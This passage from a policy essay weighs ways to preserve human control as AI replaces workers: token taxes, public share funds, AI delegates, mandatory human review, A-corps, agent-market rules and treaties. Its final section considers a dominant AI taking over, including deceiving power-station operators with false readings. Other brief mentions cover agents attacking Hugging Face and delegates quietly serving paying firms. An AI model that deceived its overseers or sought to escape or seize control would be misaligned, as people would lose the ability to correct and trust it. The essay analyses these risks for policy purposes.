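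A sharp fall in any part of the index within a year would trigger a review. With a five-point threshold, the human share of popular works could fall by four points a year, from 80 per cent to 40 per cent in a decade, without triggering one. Sahoo also suggests fixed warning levels, which would catch a slow decline if set high enough. The plan is untested, and a government that disliked an assembly's priorities could leave it understaffed.

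### Taxing the use of AI

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so replacing workers with AI could greatly reduce that revenue. Taxing the profits of the leading AI developers wouldn't make up the loss yet, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no profits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali's alternatives include taxes on data centres, chips, AI revenue and layoffs.

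Irwin and colleagues favour a *token tax*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. The tax would be a percentage of that charge, and the money would go to the country where the customer is. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres to a tax haven, and countries with no AI industry would also receive revenue. A tax on computation might be easier to audit, but the revenue from a given task would halve whenever engineers found a way to do it with half the computing.

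Developers would have an incentive to report too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to keep independent counts and report the tax due. If a cloud company could not verify a count from outside the model, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that outside verification and standard charges are both still unsolved problems, so governments would have to begin with these audits, the most intrusive method.

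A firm that ran an openly available model on its own computers would escape these checks. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how a chip is being used.

A more basic limitation of the proposal is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption. This avoids discouraging investment but also exempts most of the purchases that replace workers. The freight company would pay no token tax on the software that replaced its dispatchers, and an automated mine and an automated robot factory would pay none when they trade with each other. The tax could help fund an income for the dispatcher but would do little to save her job.

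In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a similar proposal in 2026. Their bill would tax AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever raised more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the rates would start at 2 and 3 per cent and rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent. The money would create jobs in construction, infrastructure and care. But the rates might hardly respond to the kind of wage collapse that Korinek and Suh model, because a dispatcher who takes another job at half her old pay is not unemployed.

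Some of the revenue from an AI tax could also pay for inspectors. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that such a tax could provide steady funding for oversight. Spending the money on inspectors does more for human control than paying the same amount to households, provided that the inspectors have the power to stop the activities they inspect.

### One country, then its trading partners

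In a hypothetical country, households spend $20 billion a year on AI services and firms spend $80 billion. A 10 per cent token tax on households would raise $2 billion a year if they didn't cut back. The country could impose the tax without other countries' cooperation, because its residents would pay the same tax whether their AI ran domestically or abroad.

The main worry is retaliation. Irwin and colleagues point out that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital companies. If the country sells America $50 billion of goods a year, a 5 per cent tariff could cost it $2.5 billion, more than the tax raises.

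The government then extends the tax to firms, hoping to slow the replacement of workers. Revenue should rise to $10 billion. But a design firm that spends 30 per cent of its costs on AI now has costs 3 per cent higher than its foreign rivals'. If firms respond by moving half of their AI use abroad, revenue falls to $6 billion, and machines still do the work in another country.

If all its trading partners adopt the same tax, firms gain nothing by moving, and revenue returns to $10 billion. The partners also have no reason to retaliate. Even without the United States, a group of countries would be harder to threaten than a single country. Irwin and colleagues recommend such "coalitions of the willing" and note that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

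Even a universal tax doesn't give the translator her work back. It raises the cost of the program that competes with her from $3 an hour to $3.30, and she charges $40. Raising the program's cost to match her price would take a tax of more than 1,200 per cent. A customer who secretly ran an open model would then avoid $37 of tax for every hour of translation, compared with 30 cents at the lower rate. A moderate token tax can raise money, especially if many countries adopt it, but a tax high enough to keep people in work would be very hard to enforce.

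### A share of the companies

Shares in AI companies could replace some of the income, and perhaps some of the control, that people lose as workers. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a public wealth fund that would give citizens a financial stake in AI's growth.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), which criticizes the bill, companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million would issue new shares to the Treasury until it owned half of each company. Osmonbekov describes the bill as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Reason reads the text as also covering companies such as Nvidia, Tesla and Dell.

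The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its average value each year. At the $7 trillion Sanders estimates, it would pay $350 billion, or about $1,000 a year for each American, not the $1,000 a month in Reason's headline. Reason also objects that the estimate uses current share values, which the bill would probably reduce.

The payments would give the dispatcher some money but no say in how the companies were run. A commission of seven people would hold the votes, and its representatives would sit on the companies' boards. Congressional leaders would nominate the commission's members, and the president would appoint them. Unlike competing owners, a commission that controlled both firms in the earlier game could tell both to keep people in charge, and neither would have to fear that the other would break the agreement. But a president who controlled the commission would have great influence over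 the whole industry, including the companies that supplied the army.

Citizens could hold voting shares directly instead, although many would probably sell them when they needed money. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) mentions cooperatives as another way to spread the benefits. A cooperative can leave decisions to the people they affect, but it has to compete with firms that spend less time making decisions.

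Ownership can also stop giving people power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's warning that owning capital was not enough to preserve the English landed aristocracy's influence during rapid economic growth. The aristocrats kept their estates while other people built the new industries. A fund that held only American companies could lose influence in the same way if most growth happened elsewhere.

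### AI delegates

People could also use AI to bargain for them. Kulveit and colleagues hope that *AI delegates* could represent people faithfully while keeping pace with automated firms. Early versions exist, such as Meta's Muse, a free app that can negotiate deals, complete purchases and make phone calls (The Straits Times, *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*).

A delegate could help the farmer when three energy firms each make her a low offer for her field. It could read the leases, find out what the firms pay elsewhere and contact the delegates of 50 neighbouring farmers. If all 50 refused to rent below a certain price, the firms would have to improve their offers or find land in another district. Organising that without delegates might take months. The farmers might need an exemption from competition law, like those American unions and farm cooperatives have.

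The obvious danger is that a free delegate will also serve whoever pays for it. If the supplier earns a commission from one of the energy firms, for example, the delegate may recommend that firm's lease. The farmer could ask a second delegate to check the advice, but this won't help much if both run on the same model.

Firms may also have much better delegates than people do. Irwin and colleagues cite research on "agentic inequality", meaning differences in whether people have AI agents, how many they have and how good those agents are. A firm that expects better bargaining to save it $1 million can reasonably spend $100,000 on its agent, while a household that expects to save $300 can't. Public funding could narrow the gap, as it does by paying for court-appointed lawyers.

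Delegates mainly reduce people's disadvantage in speed and knowledge, so they would help the farmer more than the dispatcher, who has nothing to withhold. But if the farmer signs whatever her delegate recommends, she has the same problem as the retired teacher whose pension fund runs without her input.

### Approving and refusing

Another approach is to require people to make certain decisions. Margaret Mitchell told CBS News that "strategic friction" can draw people's attention to critical issues they might otherwise overlook, although technology companies usually try to remove every delay from their products. Developers, or the organisations that use their products, would decide in advance which steps must involve a person. The requirement is meant to preserve people's skills as well as their authority.

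Whether human review keeps people in control depends on whether the reviewer can refuse. Suppose software in a benefits office recommends ending a family's payments. One officer gets 200 such cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. She sees only a name, a score and a button, and her manager asks for an explanation whenever she disagrees with the software. Another officer gets 20 cases a day. He can read the file, telephone the family and keep the payments going while he investigates, without being penalized. Both officers would satisfy a law that requires "a human decision", but only the second can realistically refuse.

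A better law would therefore specify how many cases an officer may handle, what information she must see, and what happens to the family if she refuses. It would also protect her from dismissal for refusing too often. These rules cost money, so an office under pressure to save will be tempted to keep the button but give her less time for each case.

The cases described earlier don't show that more human review always leads to better decisions. At the software company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common without an obvious fall in quality, though AI reviewers had taken over much of the checking. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes suggest that giving people formal responsibility is not enough. Neither case is a controlled test of a rule requiring people to make decisions.

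Even a competent reviewer can add more mistakes than she removes. If software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent wrong, there are 50 mistakes. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them leaves 20. If she also wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 10, for a total of about 30. If she wrongly overturns 4 per cent, she adds 38, for a total of 58.

The careful reviewer's task gets harder as the software improves. If the software gets only ten decisions wrong, she catches six but changes about ten correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving about 14 mistakes instead of ten. An office that cares only about accuracy should then remove her. People might still want her to keep the power to refuse, but they would have to accept a few more mistakes. That may be worthwhile for arrests, evictions and the use of force, where control matters most, but not for bus timetables.

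### Who is responsible for an agent?

A person who wants to challenge a decision has to know who made it. This is difficult with AI agents because a company can create thousands of copies and delete them the same day. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents act through "A-corps", legal entities with human owners and their own assets. If an agent broke a contract with a farmer, she could sue the A-corp without first proving which copy was to blame.

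This would make it harder for firms to blame an untraceable machine, and it would give each A-corp's owner a reason to supervise its agents. But an A-corp with $10,000 in the bank can't pay for $1 million of damage. Regulators could require a minimum amount of capital or insurance, just as many countries require drivers to be insured. Liability would do less against a slow loss of human influence, because no individual would have a clear claim for damages.

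One objection to A-corps is that they would speed up disempowerment by giving automated businesses a convenient legal form. *How to Count AIs* replies that the returns from automating human labour will go somewhere with or without A-corps, and that governments can still use familiar policies against inequality. It also argues that an owner would not naturally let an agent spend the A-corp's assets on the agent's own aims. That safeguard works only while the owner monitors the accounts. The paper looks to political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment.

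### Markets in which agents trade

Identification also matters when agents deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who can set the rules. If the freight company runs all the agents involved, it can govern them alone. If its agents book loads on an exchange shared with other companies, they follow common rules, and the freight company cannot correct the other companies' agents. On the open internet, its agents may meet unfamiliar agents, and no central authority governs any of them.

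The operator of a freight exchange could require every agent to have a registered owner and to get a person's approval before spending above a set limit. It could also suspend trading when prices moved abnormally, as stock exchanges do. To make tacit collusion harder, it could delay telling sellers what their rivals charge. A seller might pose as a buyer to see those prices sooner, which is one reason to check identities. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing.

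Such rules could stop a pricing spiral or a cascade of bad orders, but they wouldn't require anyone to hire a dispatcher. If compliance were expensive, companies might also move their trade to exchanges with weaker rules or to the open internet. Formal authority over every agent isn't enough either, since OpenAI had it in July 2026 and its agents still attacked Hugging Face.

### Agreements to slow adoption

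Kulveit and colleagues think that whether limits on AI succeed will depend on international coordination. If only some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI, the countries whose people had the least power might end up with the strongest economies. A treaty could let several countries keep people in important jobs without any country falling behind the others. It could also give workers time to organise while employers still needed them.

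AI adoption is harder to check than the training of large models, which requires conspicuous amounts of hardware and electricity. Two countries might agree that people must decide on all large loans. Inspectors could find a signature on every loan and still not know whether anyone had read the application. To find out, they would have to observe the work or send in test cases, and governments would rarely permit either in their armies. A limit on the total computing used to run AI would be easier to check, but it would slow medical research as well as the replacement of bank staff.

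AI could make such agreements easier or harder to enforce. *human empowerment in an ai society*, a forum post, suggests that AI could help inspectors monitor compliance without exposing private information, but could also defeat the methods they use to detect cheating. Countries that joined could also charge a levy on imports from those that refused, as the European Union does for the carbon emissions of certain imported goods. They would need to know how much of the work on each import AI had done, and even the manufacturer might have trouble working that out.

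### Remedies against a dominant system

Some of these measures would also make a takeover by one system harder.

| Remedy | Effect on the danger from a dominant system |
|---|---|
| **Token tax** | Little direct effect, though it could fund inspectors and justify a register of chips |
| **Public ownership** | Could let board members stop a dangerous project, but could also put control of many companies in a few hands |
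| **AI delegates** | Very little, because a system that can overpower everyone doesn't have to bargain |
| **Required human decisions** | Substantial if people keep physical control of weapons, power stations and data centres |
| **Identification and liability** | Useful for tracing suspicious agents early on, but useless once courts can't enforce their orders |
| **Rules for agent markets** | Might slow a system that was buying computing power or hiding transactions |
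| **International agreements** | Substantial if they limit the most capable systems, but little if they cover only commercial adoption |

Requiring people to make some decisions helps guard against both a single dominant AI and many less capable ones, because a takeover is harder when more people have to cooperate with it. Keeping human operators in a power station, for example, also preserves their skills and their ability to strike. But the operators need to be able to run the station without the AI. A dominant system that controlled their instruments could show them false readings so that they kept approving its decisions.

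Tax inspectors could also use a chip register to find firms that secretly ran their own models, and safety inspectors could use it to find a developer that was secretly training a much more powerful model. Neither group could learn from the register what the chips were computing, so they would still need the right to enter a data centre and have the machines switched off.
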